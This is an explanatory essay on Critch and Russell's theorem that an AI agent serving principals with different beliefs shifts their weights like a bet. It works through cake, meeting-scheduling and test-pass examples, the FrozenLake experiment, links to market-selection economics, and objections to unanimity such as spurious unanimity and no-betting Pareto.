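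This combined problem is the *mixture POMDP*. Its states are pairs (j, s), where j is the result of the toss and s is a state in principal j's model. (The formal definitions in the two 2017 papers also multiply the observation probabilities by the coin's probability, which would count it twice. Desai and colleagues omit this extra factor.) A policy's expected utility in the mixture is w₁ times its value to Alice plus w₂ times its value to Bob, which is the sum above. So a policy is Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob if and only if, for some weights, it is the best policy for a single decision-maker facing the mixture.

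A policy for a single decision-maker is best if, at every history, it picks the action with the highest expected utility, assuming it will do the same at every later step. This is Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, and it lets one find the best policy by starting at the last step and working backwards. Critch and Russell point out that this version of the principle needs no assumption about the form of the utility function, so it also covers a principal who cares about the order in which things happen.

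Let α stand for the robot's choice at history hᵢ, which may be a random choice among actions. Since the robot doesn't know how the coin fell, the expected utility of α in the mixture is

P(B = 1 | hᵢ) × E₁[U₁ | hᵢ, α] + P(B = 2 | hᵢ) × E₂[U₂ | hᵢ, α].

Here E₁[U₁ | hᵢ, α] is the utility that Alice's model predicts for Alice if the robot chooses α now and follows the policy from then on. The probabilities of B come from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each result by the probability it gave to the evidence. So P(B = j | hᵢ) is proportional to

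w_j × P_j(o₁, …, oᵢ | do(a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)).

The last factor is the probability that principal j gave to the robot's observations, given what the robot did. To turn the two products into probabilities, one divides both by their sum. The sum is the same for every α, so leaving it out doesn't change which α is best. The robot should therefore choose α to maximise

w₁ × P₁(o₁, …, oᵢ | do(a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)) × E₁[U₁ | hᵢ, α] + w₂ × P₂(o₁, …, oᵢ | do(a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)) × E₂[U₂ | hᵢ, α].

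By the theorem, a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights, its choice at every history maximises this sum. With more than two principals, the sum has one term for each.

Each principal's beliefs appear twice in the sum. The robot uses Alice's model to predict what an action will do for Alice, even if Bob thinks that model is wrong. It also multiplies Alice's weight by the probability that her model assigned to the observations so far. Bayes' rule ordinarily gives more weight to a model that predicts well, but here a good prediction also gives more weight to the utility of the person who holds that model.

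The hidden coin is only a device for the proof, so Alice and Bob needn't believe in it. Critch calls B "merely a fiction" that ties a claim about how the world works to a claim about which utility function is right. He speculates that someone unknowingly acting on such a mixture of outlooks would favour different values as evidence came in, and that this might feel to them like discovering the answer to a moral question.

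The "only if" half of the theorem needs a small qualification, because a Pareto-optimal policy has to satisfy the recursion only at histories that it can reach. Suppose the robot also serves coffee after dividing the cake, and its policy is always to give a red cake to Alice. The policy may also specify what to do with the coffee after giving a red cake to Bob, but that never happens, so this instruction doesn't affect anyone's expectations. A bad instruction for that case would violate the recursion, but the policy would still be Pareto-optimal.

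### Why the formula says "do"

The notation do(a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁), from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that we treat the actions as set from outside and infer nothing from them about what caused them. Critch explains P_j(o | do(a)) as the probability principal j would assign to the observations if the robot's policy were to take exactly those actions whatever it saw.

An ordinary conditional probability would give the wrong answer. Suppose the robot follows the bet and has just given Alice the whole cake, which it does only if the cake is red. Given that Alice has the cake, both principals are certain that it was red, so both conditional probabilities equal 1. If the robot used these probabilities to decide who gets the coffee, it would ignore that Alice had predicted the colour and Bob had not. With the do-notation, the probability of red is still 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, because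 a robot ordered to give Alice the cake would have done so whatever the cake's colour.

We can also see this from the product of probabilities in each principal's model. The factors π(aᵢ | hᵢ) are the same in both models, so they cancel when Bayes' rule compares the two results of the toss. The robot's choice of action is therefore no evidence about the coin, though the effects of that action may be. If the robot turns on a lamp and the cake then looks green, Bob gets credit for having expected a green cake in lamplight, but not for having guessed that the robot would turn on the lamp. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) makes the same point about sequence models that generate their own actions. Such a model draws false conclusions about hidden causes if it treats its actions as ordinary evidence, and it can learn only from their effects.

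Desai and colleagues write the probability as conditional on the actions, without the "do". Their formula gives the right weights only if this probability is also read causally.

### The theorem applied to the cake and the meeting

With equal starting weights, seeing a red cake changes Alice's weight to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving the whole cake to Alice now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, splitting it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 1.5. If the cake is green, the weights swap and Bob gets the whole cake.

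Other starting weights lead to other Pareto-optimal policies. In each case, the robot splits the cake if Alice's share of the total weight is between 1/3 and 2/3 after the robot sees the colour.

| Alice's starting weight | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/19 | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 | Split | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
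| 9/11 to 18/19 | All to Alice | Split | 29 | 18 |
| Above 18/19 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

The bet is the best policy when the starting weight on Alice is between about 18% and about 82%. Always splitting the cake isn't in the table because no starting weights make it the best policy, since the bet is better for both principals.

The theorem also explains the lopsided policy that Ana and Ben preferred for their project review. If the client can come, which Ana thought 90% likely and Ben 40%, equal starting weights become proportional to 0.9 for Ana and 0.4 for Ben. Monday at ten scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 10.2, and Wednesday with the client there scores 0.9 × 7 + 0.4 × 7 = 9.1. If she can't come, the weights are proportional to 0.1 and 0.6. Friday scores 6, and the next best slot, Thursday, scores 3.5. The assistant therefore books Monday at ten if the client can come and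 Friday if she can't.

If the assistant had kept equal weights after the reply, it would have booked Wednesday if the client could come and Monday at ten if she couldn't. Ana expects 7.3 from that policy and 9.0 from the one with unequal weights, while Ben expects 4.6 and 7.2.

### Choosing among tied policies

The cake case is unusually symmetrical. Suppose Alice is still 90% sure that the cake is red, but Bob is now 60% sure that it is red. With equal starting weights, a red cake leaves the weights in the ratio 3 to 2, which is close enough that the robot splits the cake. A green cake leaves them in the ratio 1 to 4, so Bob gets all of it. Alice expects 0.9 × 20 = 18 from this policy, less than the 20 she would get if the robot always split the cake. Bob expects 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 24. The policy is Pareto-optimal, but Alice will refuse it if the cake would be split evenly without an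 agreement.

Alice and Bob both prefer the following policy to the split. The robot gives a green cake to Bob. It gives all of a red cake to Alice with probability 1/4 and otherwise splits it. Alice then expects 20.25 and Bob 21. This policy satisfies the theorem when Alice's starting weight is 4/7, because a red cake then makes the robot indifferent between splitting it and giving it all to Alice. But the theorem allows any way of breaking this tie. Alice would again expect only 18 if the robot always split a red cake, and if it always gave her the whole cake, she would expect 27 and Bob only 12.

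Critch lists both difficulties among the limits of his result. The theorem doesn't account for what each party could get without an agreement, and when policies tie, it doesn't determine a unique pair of expected utilities. He suggests changing the utility functions very slightly so that the frontier curves and each pair of weights determines one point.

### Shared beliefs bring back fixed weights

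Suppose Alice and Bob have the same beliefs. They then give the same probability to every sequence of observations, so P₁(o₁, …, oᵢ | do(a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)) and P₂(o₁, …, oᵢ | do(a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)) are always equal. The common factor drops out, and the robot maximises

E[w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ | hᵢ, α],

with the same w₁ and w₂ at every step. Critch and Russell present this as a corollary of their theorem and identify it with Harsanyi's formula. If both principals are 90% sure that the cake is red, equal starting weights become 0.45 each after a red cake and 0.05 each after a green one, and the robot splits the cake in both cases.

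The robot still learns from what it observes. In the meeting example, if Ana and Ben both thought the client had a 90% chance of coming, the assistant would need the client's reply to know whether Wednesday would work. The reply would change what the assistant expected from each slot, but not the weight it gave Ana relative to Ben.

The principals need to agree only about what the agent will observe for the weights to stay fixed. Suppose Alice thinks there are nuts in the cake and Bob thinks there aren't, and the robot has no way of finding out. If they agree about everything the robot can detect, their weights stay in the same ratio. The robot still uses Alice's belief about the nuts to work out what a slice is worth to her, and Bob's belief to work out what one is worth to him. Its objective is then a fixed weighted sum of two expectations, each under a different prior. Unlike the corollary's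 objective, this sum generally isn't the expectation of one combined utility function.

### When a weight is zero

Because the theorem allows a starting weight of zero, its "if and only if" holds for weak Pareto optimality, which both Critch and Desai et al. formally define, but not for the strong version in Critch and Russell's paper. The weighted-sum lemma has the same limitation.

This problem also has a form that arises only when the principals hold different beliefs. Suppose Alice is certain that the cake is red, Bob is still 90% sure that it is green, and all the starting weight is on Alice. If the cake is red, the robot gives it to Alice. If it is green, Alice's weight of 1 is multiplied by the probability of 0 that she gave to a green cake, and Bob's weight was 0 from the start. Every action then scores zero, so the theorem allows any of them, including giving the cake to Alice. But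 giving a green cake to Bob would raise his expectation from 0 to 27 without lowering Alice's, because she is certain that the cake won't be green. Always giving the cake to Alice is therefore weakly but not strongly Pareto-optimal.

The theorem holds for the strong definition if every starting weight must be positive. Positive weights always give a strongly Pareto-optimal policy, as already shown. The converse holds when there are finitely many states, actions, observations and steps, because the region of achievable expectations then has only straight edges. At any strongly Pareto-optimal point, we can therefore tilt a horizontal or vertical supporting line slightly to make both weights positive. In the example, any positive weight on Bob gets him the green cake.

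### What the theorem assumes

The principals must know each other's priors, though Critch and Russell add in a footnote that a "persistent disagreement" that the agent cannot mediate would be enough. The agent also needs a complete model of each principal's beliefs and utilities before it starts. A reviewer for NIPS (2018) objected to the term "reinforcement learning" in the title of Desai and colleagues' paper because the agent calculates its policy from these models and does not learn it from rewards.

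The agent has full memory, so its choice at each step can depend on everything it has observed and done so far. The robot needs this memory to settle the bet, because it must still know the colour when it picks up the knife. The agent can also choose between policies at random before it starts. The task ends after a known number of steps.

The principals choose the policy in advance, both know what it is, and it stays in force. If the cake turns out to be green, Alice would now rather have it split, but she has no way to intervene in this model. Critch and Russell leave to future work the case where principals keep some control over the agent after its creation.

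Finally, the model assumes a sharp boundary between the agent and its environment. Critch calls this assumption "Cartesian" and notes that it fails for a machine that others can copy or simulate. Someone with a copy of the robot could test it on a red cake and a green one to learn in advance what it would do with each.

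## How the weights move as observations come in

The probability by which the theorem multiplies each principal's starting weight is a product with one factor per observation, so the agent can update the weights as it goes. If R is the ratio of the first principal's weight to the second's, then

Rᵢ = Rᵢ₋₁ × P₁(oᵢ | o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, do(a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)) / P₂(oᵢ | o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, do(a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)).

If the first principal thought an observation twice as likely as the second did, the ratio of the first principal's weight to the second's doubles. If both thought it equally likely, the ratio stays the same, even if the observation surprised them both.

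### Ten days of tests

Suppose Ana and Ben's assistant runs an automated test of their software once a day. Ana is sure the test passes with probability 0.8 on any given day, and Ben is sure the probability is 0.5. Both start with a weight of 0.5. A pass multiplies the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and a failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so one failure almost exactly cancels two passes. The order of the results doesn't affect the final weights.

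After ten days, the assistant has a free week to spend on Ana's project, Ben's project, or both. Each project is worth 20 to its owner and nothing to the other person, while dividing the week is worth 13 to each of them. The assistant should divide the week if Ana's weight is between 0.35 and 0.65.

| Passes in 10 days | Ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's | Ana's weight | Who gets the week |
|---|---|---|---|
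| 5 | 0.11 | 0.10 | Ben |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.30 | Ben |
| 7 | 1.72 | 0.63 | Both |
| 8 | 6.87 | 0.87 | Ana |
| 9 | 27.5 | 0.96 | Ana |

Ana and Ben both prefer this policy in advance to one that always divides the week. Ana expects 16.2 from it and Ben expects 18.1, while each would expect 13 from always dividing the week. Before the first test, each also expects their own weight to rise, to an average of 0.55 after the test.

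### The long run

The natural logarithm of the ratio is easier to follow over many days, because its daily changes add. A pass adds 0.47 to the logarithm and a failure subtracts 0.92. If Ana is right and the test passes 80% of the time, the average change is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 ≈ 0.19 a day. After 24 passes in 30 days, the ratio is about 325 to 1 and Ben's weight is 0.3%. In the long run, the share of passes settles near 80%, so Ben's weight tends to zero.

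This rate of 0.19 is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of Ben's forecast from the truth. For true probabilities p and forecast probabilities q, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x)/q(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible results x. It measures how far, on average, the forecast falls behind the true probabilities with each observation. It is zero for a perfect forecast and positive for any other. It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping the truth and the forecast changes it. If the true rate were 0.5, Ana would lose ground at 0.22 a day.

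If the true rate is 0.8, there is still a 12% chance that the test passes six times or fewer in ten days, which puts Ben ahead. After 30 days, the chance that he is ahead is under 3%.

A principal who learns the truth late does not recover the lost weight. Suppose Ben starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely and learns from the results. After 800 passes in 1,000 days, his forecast for the next day is almost the same as Ana's. But her original belief gave the whole record about 32 times the probability that his did, so from equal starting weights she now has 97%. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) gives a general form of this result for traders in a market. Among traders who all learn the truth, those with more unknown quantities to estimate learn more slowly and eventually lose wealth to the others.

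If both principals are wrong, the log ratio drifts at D(truth‖Ben) − D(truth‖Ana) a day, which favours whoever has the smaller divergence. With a true rate of 0.7, Ana gains about 0.05 a day. With a true rate of 0.65, both forecasts are off by 0.15, but Ben gains about 0.015 a day because Ana's forecast gives failures too low a probability. Random variation would hide this small drift for years. The average of their two forecasts would be exactly right in this case, but all the weight eventually goes to Ben. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* criticises markets for the same effect, arguing that by selecting the most accurate agent, they destroy the accuracy that comes from balancing opposite biases.

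At a true rate of about 0.661, the two divergences are equal, so the log ratio has no drift. It wanders at random, and given enough time each principal will repeatedly hold nearly all the weight.

### Which predictions earn weight

Neither project in the ten-day example depended on the test, so Ana could win the week by being right about something that had no bearing on how to spend it. The rule counts everything the agent observes, even football scores, so a principal who predicts many trivial things slightly better can overtake one who is right about something important. Twenty independent football forecasts a day, each moving the log ratio by 0.01 on average in Ben's favour, would slightly outweigh Ana's 0.19 from the tests. Whoever chooses the agent's data therefore also influences whose interests it will serve.

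A disagreement doesn't shift the weights if the agent's observations never bear on it, as with the undetectable nuts in Alice and Bob's cake. The agent's own actions often determine which disagreements get tested. If Ana thinks a rewrite of the billing code would work and Ben thinks it would fail, neither gains weight from this disagreement unless the assistant tries the rewrite or sees other evidence about it. Evidence that reaches Ana and Ben but not the assistant doesn't change their weights.

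Settling a bet can be reason enough to make an observation, even when making it does some harm. Suppose Alice and Bob's cake is in a closed box, and opening the box early makes the cake go stale, which lowers each person's utility by 5 units whatever their share. If the robot leaves the box closed and splits the cake, each gets 20. If it opens the box and gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 27 − 5 = 22. Both therefore want the box opened, although neither cares about the colour, and they would accept any loss below 7 units. If they had the same beliefs about the colour, opening the box would spoil the cake for no benefit.

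This follows from the mixture POMDP, in which the colour is evidence about the hidden coin and so about whose utility to serve. An agent that follows the theorem might therefore spend shared time or money finding out which principal was right.

### Shifting priorities and ordinary learning

Critch says that the change in weights resembles Bayesian updating algebraically but has a different meaning. The ten-day example shows the difference clearly because nobody in it learns anything about the software. On day 11, Ana still gives the test an 80% chance of passing and Ben still gives it 50%. The assistant has changed only how much Ana's wishes count, not its view of how good her project is.

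Now suppose that Ana and Ben want the same thing. They must decide whether to release the software on day 11. A release is worth 10 to each of them if that day's test passes and −20 if it fails, and waiting is worth 0. Ana expects 4 from a release and Ben expects −5. With equal weights, the weighted sum is −0.5, so the assistant waits. After eight passes, the sum is 0.87 × 4 − 0.13 × 5 ≈ 2.9, so the assistant releases. Here the weights only combine two forecasts into one, a 76% chance of a pass, so the change in weights is ordinary learning and doesn't sacrifice either person's interests.

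In most real cases the principals would differ in both beliefs and utilities, and the same weights would determine how much each principal's beliefs and utilities count. If the designer let observations change the weights on beliefs but not on utilities, the policy would generally no longer be ex ante Pareto optimal.

The theorem also leaves out what the agent knows. If the assistant had good evidence from the start that the true pass rate was 0.8, it could release the software on the first day, with an expected gain of 4 for both principals, but with equal weights it would wait. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, objects that the construction is socially suboptimal when the agent has better information than its principals, and suggests trying to unify their probabilities instead. In the release example, this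 seems right to me.

 Ben would see it differently, since by his own forecast an early release is a loss.

### An agent on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tested the rule in FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent moves north, south, east or west towards a goal. They gave the grid two kinds of goal. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move works as intended. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to a neighbouring square it did not aim for. The agent always sees its own position. They computed its policy by point-based value iteration, which calculates the value of acting at a sample of the agent's possible beliefs, in this case 331 of them.

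In the first run the ice was not slippery. The agent first headed for goal 2, in the top-right corner. By the ninth frame it had made eight moves without a slip, and it turned downwards towards goal 1. Each move without a slip multiplies the ratio of Principal 1's weight to Principal 2's by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight of them multiply it by about 6. For example, a starting weight of 0.3 for Principal 1 would have risen to 0.72.

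In the second run the ice was slippery, and the first move failed. Principal 1 had given that result a probability of zero, so Principal 1's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. No later observation could have restored the weight. Clean moves shift weight toward Principal 1 more slowly, because a slippery lake still produces eight of them in a row about 17% of the time.

Desai and colleagues also examined when a losing principal would notice that it was losing, since it might then be tempted to stop cooperating. From each position along the two paths, they simulated 100 continuations in the losing principal's model. On the firm ice, Principal 2 kept expecting a high reward until the ninth frame, because in its model a slip could come at any moment and would end Principal 1's claim. The estimate then fell sharply. On the slippery ice, Principal 1's estimate fell sharply right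 after the first slip.

The experiment confirms that an agent built this way settles bets as the theorem predicts, but it is very small. One NIPS reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues pointed out that the grid has very few states and that each principal's model is fully observable, although the theorem covers partially observable ones. Another asked for more experiments. A third complaint was that the method requires the principals' beliefs as input, which people may be unwilling or unable to state precisely enough.

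The cake example also shows that principals can have a reason to lie about their beliefs, although one reviewer thought they wouldn't because an accurate model earns weight. If Alice claims to be only 50% sure that the cake is red, a red cake still gives her 83% of the weight and so the whole cake. A green cake leaves her with 36%, which is enough for a split. Her expectation under her real beliefs rises from 27 to 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, while Bob's falls from 27 to 18.

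### Traders who predict badly

Economists had already found the same arithmetic when they asked whether markets eliminate investors with poor forecasts. Suppose traders divide a supply of goods every day and can trade claims on every possible event. If utility is the logarithm of consumption and everyone discounts the future equally, each trader's share of the goods in a Pareto-optimal division equals their current weight. With Ana and Ben's forecasts and equal starting weights, Ana would consume 87% of the goods after eight passes in ten days.

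Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that among agents with the same discount factor who choose their own savings, the market drives out those who predict inaccurately. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the analysis to Pareto-optimal allocations in general, and found that who survives depends only on discount factors and beliefs, not on attitudes to risk.

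Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, explain the result with traders who each hold a different fixed belief about the same repeated event. Over an infinite future, almost every sequence that one trader expects seems impossible to the others, so they sell that trader all their claims on it. If one trader's belief is correct, that trader ends up owning the claims on what happens.

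The result holds only if the total supply of goods stays within fixed bounds. In a market, it also requires *complete* trading, meaning that people can bet on every event. Blume and Easley's 2008 survey gives an example without complete trading. Two traders save by buying the same asset. One knows that the asset doubles their money each period, while the other believes that it triples their money. The optimist saves more, and the better-informed trader has no other asset to use to bet against the optimist. The better-informed trader's share of their joint wealth falls from half to under 2% in ten periods.

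An AI agent's ability to base its actions on any observation corresponds to complete trading in these markets. If an assistant forgets some observations or can't act on them, its principals can't use it to bet on those observations, and the better predictor may not gain. All-or-nothing choices also make losses more abrupt than in these markets. A losing trader's consumption shrinks gradually towards zero, whereas Ben gets none of the assistant's free week as soon as his weight falls below 0.35.

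### Patience moves the weights too

Weights can also shift without any disagreement about facts. A *discount factor* is the value a principal places on a benefit one step from now, as a fraction of the value of the same benefit today. Suppose one principal has a factor of 0.99 and the other 0.90. Seen from the start, a benefit at step 20 counts for 0.99²⁰ of its value to the first and 0.90²⁰ to the second. If the agent restates both utilities afresh at step 20, it has to put these factors into the weights, which multiplies their ratio by (0.99/0.90)²⁰ ≈ 6.7. Equal starting weights become 0.87 and 0.13. (In Critch's formula, the discounting is already inside the utilities.)

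Pitis shows the effect of keeping the weights fixed instead, using an agent that serves two objectives, work and play. Each day of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and each day of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing once and then working forever has a total value of 3.20, working from the start has 3.00, and playing forever has 1.00. The agent therefore plays on the first day and plans to work from the second. But if it starts every day with equal weights, it faces the same choice each time and plays forever, which is the worst of the three plans.

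If the agent instead carries weights of 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work into the second day, working from then on scores 2.70 and playing once more scores 2.68, so it keeps to its plan. Pitis proves that updating the weights this way is the general solution. When objectives have different discount factors, no fixed weights can satisfy Harsanyi-style axioms and also keep today's plans consistent with tomorrow's choices. Multiplying each weight by its objective's discount factor at every step meets both requirements, and the agent needs to store only one extra number per objective.

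This shift is a trade rather than a bet, because both principals know from the start that the patient one will gain weight, and the impatient one accepts this in return for more influence early on. When their beliefs also differ, the two effects multiply. If Ana is right about the daily test but has a discount factor of 0.90 against Ben's 0.99, her log ratio still grows, but by about 0.10 a day instead of 0.19. If her factor is 0.80, Ben gains weight in the long run despite his worse forecasts.

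Over a long period, the rule can leave an agent serving preferences that people no longer have. Pitis proposes *historical discounting*, in which the accumulated factors gradually fade and current preferences take over. In one example, preferences change over the first ten steps until the agent's principals would like it to play every tenth step. Without fading, the agent plays once and works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the preferences of the first step. If the agent keeps 98% of the accumulated factors at each step, it plays once, works for 50 steps and then plays every tenth step, which is worth 3.198 by the same preferences.

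## Whether principals should agree to a policy that works like a bet

Critch says that principals with different beliefs "must" accept shifting weights, since they would otherwise pass up changes to the policy that both of them want. That follows from the definition of Pareto optimality. Whether Alice and Bob should want a policy that is Pareto-optimal in this sense is another matter, and an argument that they should needs four premises:

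1. Each principal should rank policies by their own prior.
2. If both prefer one policy to another before the agent starts, they should choose it.
3. Their disagreement would survive discussion.
4. Both will keep to the policy once it is running.

If all four are true, the robot should give the cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, instead of splitting it. Each expects this policy to be worth 27, compared with 20 from splitting the cake. Most objections from economists concern the appeal to unanimity.

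### Trusting one's own probabilities

Alice seems to have to use her own probabilities, because if she thought another number was more accurate, she would adopt it as her own.

But suppose Alice will say only that the chance of a red cake is between 60% and 95%. The bet is then worth between 18 and 28.5 to her. In a model by the economist Truman Bewley, such a person prefers one option to another only if it is better at every probability she finds plausible. Alice then has no preference between the bet and the split, so the argument does not apply. If her range is instead 70% to 95%, and Bob has the same range for green, the bet is worth at least 21 to each and both still want it.

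In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) ask whether people who know that others disagree should think harder about trusting their own probabilities. They answer "Perhaps so", but keep the standard assumption of exact probabilities to study differences in belief in isolation.

### Agreeing for contradictory reasons

The best-known objection to unanimity comes from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel at dawn, though either can still back out. Each assigns utility 1 to winning, 0 to calling the duel off and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each therefore prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. Both men put their own chance at 85% or more, so both prefer to fight.

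If the duelists shared a belief about who would win, at most one of them could have a chance of winning above 5/6, and the other would back out. Their combined expected utility from the duel would be −4, whoever was the better shot. They agree to the duel only because they disagree both about who should win and about who will, and the two disagreements cancel out. Philippe Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*.

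The cake bet has the same structure. If Alice and Bob both gave red probability q, the bet would be worth 30q to Alice and 30(1 − q) to Bob. That totals 30 for any q, while the split totals 40. The objection also holds without adding their utilities. Alice gains from the bet only if q is above 2/3 and Bob only if q is below 1/3, so no shared belief could make both of them want it.

People may trade because their tastes differ or because their beliefs differ. Gilboa and colleagues (2014) compare two trades that the same equations describe. In one, Alice likes an apple as much as two bananas, Bob likes a banana as much as two apples, and they swap fruit. In the other, Ann gives a probability of 2/3 to oil costing more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill gives it 1/3, and they bet a dollar each on the outcome. Nobody has a reason to talk Alice out of liking apples, but Ann and Bill can't both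 be right about oil.

Critch's theorem does not distinguish between these cases. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that red and green are equally likely, but have different tastes. To Alice, a whole red cake is worth 54 and half of one is worth 36, while a whole green cake is worth 6 and half of one is worth 4. Bob's tastes are the reverse. The bet again has an expected value of 27 for each of them, and splitting the cake has an expected value of 20. Every product of a probability and a utility in the robot's calculation is the same as in the original case. Yet here the policy gives the cake to the person who likes it, and under their shared belief its total expected value is 54, compared with 40 for splitting.

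The strength of the objection to the bet depends on what probabilities are. On one view, they are only part of a mathematical description of someone's choices, so a difference in probabilities deserves the same respect as a difference in tastes, and the objection fails. If probabilities are instead measurable facts, Alice and Bob can look up the right one and the problem disappears. Gilboa and colleagues take a middle position, that beliefs can be mistaken but nobody can say for certain whose are. This fits most questions a team would disagree about, such as whether a product will sell.

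### The right to bet

Defenders of the policy can reply that adults may bet if they like. Alice and Bob know the odds, each risks only their own share, and nobody else loses anything. Gilboa and colleagues (2004) argue only that society shouldn't cite the agreement as justification for the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place. Contracts already contain bets. For example, if a seller expects a company to grow and the buyer doubts it, they can make part of the price depend on next year's sales. Critch and Russell expect contracts between parties with different beliefs to settle bets implicitly, and suggest that making this explicit could make a contract more attractive to both.

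The reply is convincing for a single bet that both people understand. It is weaker for a rule that places bets on their behalf, because people who occasionally bet on a horse race haven't agreed to everything such a rule would bet on. Critch notes that under a Pareto-optimal policy, there is no further bet that the policy could settle and both principals would want. The agent therefore bets on every disagreement that its observations can settle, whenever the stakes make this worthwhile, including disagreements that the principals never thought of as wagers.

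Some of these bets also destroy things. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2012) describes a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about the filling of a pillow. Each was 90% sure he was right, the stake was $100, and to settle the bet they had to cut open the pillow and share the $50 cost of replacing it. Each expected to gain 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 − 25 = $55, even though together they were certain to lose $50.

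It also matters who chose the policy. Alice and Bob's decision to buy a robot together is like a private contract, but an employer that imposes an assistant on its staff is making something more like a public decision, and can't justify it by their consent.

### One belief for the whole group

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995) showed that a designer who wants to avoid bets generally cannot give the agent one probability for each event and one utility function, each built from those of the principals, if the agent must also respect every unanimous preference. In Brandl's version, the group's preferences must match one member's unless all members have the same beliefs or all have the same utility function.

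A small example shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose the robot can give Alice either 8 units of utility for certain or 10 if the cake is red. Alice values the gamble at 9, so she prefers it. Bob is unaffected either way, so the group must prefer it too. If Alice's utility has any weight, the group's probability for red must be above 80%. Now suppose the robot can give Bob either 8 for certain or 10 if the cake is green, with Alice unaffected. By the same reasoning, the group's probability for green must be above 80%. The two probabilities can't both be above 80%, so either Alice's or Bob's utility must have a weight of zero.

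An agent that follows Critch's theorem avoids this by not applying a single belief to everyone. It uses Alice's 90% for what happens to Alice and Bob's 90% for what happens to Bob, so it takes both gambles. A designer who wants both people to count must either accept this use of separate beliefs or disregard some unanimous preferences.

### Which agreements should count

Several weaker conditions do that. They differ in which agreements they discard.

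| Condition | What it requires | Result for the cake |
|---|---|---|
| Full Pareto | Everyone prefers the option by their own belief | The bet is better |
| Restricted Pareto | Everyone also agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes | No ranking, because they disagree about the colour |
| No-betting Pareto | Some single belief would also make everyone prefer it | Neither is better |
| Unanimity Pareto | Everyone would also prefer it by each other member's belief | Neither is better |
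| Belief-neutral efficiency | The option is Pareto-optimal under every weighted average of the members' beliefs | The split is efficient and the bet is not |

*Restricted Pareto* comes from Gilboa and colleagues (2004). On its own, it does not rank the bet against the split. But if the group must also rank all options as an expected-utility maximiser would, it implies that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that the group's probabilities are weighted sums of the members' probabilities.

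The proof of the second result starts from an event that everyone gives a 50% chance. All the members are then indifferent between getting x if it happens and y if it doesn't, and getting the reverse. The group must be indifferent as well, so it also gives the event a 50% chance. With a rich enough set of events, it follows that the group's probability must be a linear function of the members' probabilities, even for events they disagree about. The theorem doesn't determine the weights in this function, and further conditions are needed to rule out negative ones. With equal weights on both utilities, the robot splits the cake whatever weights it gives to the two beliefs.

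*No-betting Pareto*, proposed by Gilboa and colleagues (2014), is more permissive. In their example, Agnes has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose the $1 million invested if it failed. She thinks success is 90% likely but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks it is 30% likely and puts up the million in return for half the profit, so he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. The deal would be good for both of them at any shared probability above 1/6, so it shares a risk and doesn't depend on their disagreement.

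An agent can apply this test using the principals' utilities without knowing their beliefs, which is useful when it can't easily find out what they believe. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when, for every weighting of the people involved, their weighted total utility is higher under the new option in at least one state of the world. With equal weights, the cake bet gives a total of 30 whether the cake is red or green, while the split gives 40 in both cases, so the bet fails the test.

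The test lets some near-bets through. Suppose a deal helps Alice if the chance of a red cake is above 50%, and Bob if it is below 60%. Both gain at 55%, so the deal passes even if Alice believes the chance is 90% and Bob believes it is 10%. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter test, *Unanimity Pareto*, which requires that both people gain according to each person's beliefs. This deal fails because Bob loses according to Alice's belief. The deal between Agnes and Barry still passes, because it is good for both at 30% and at 90%.

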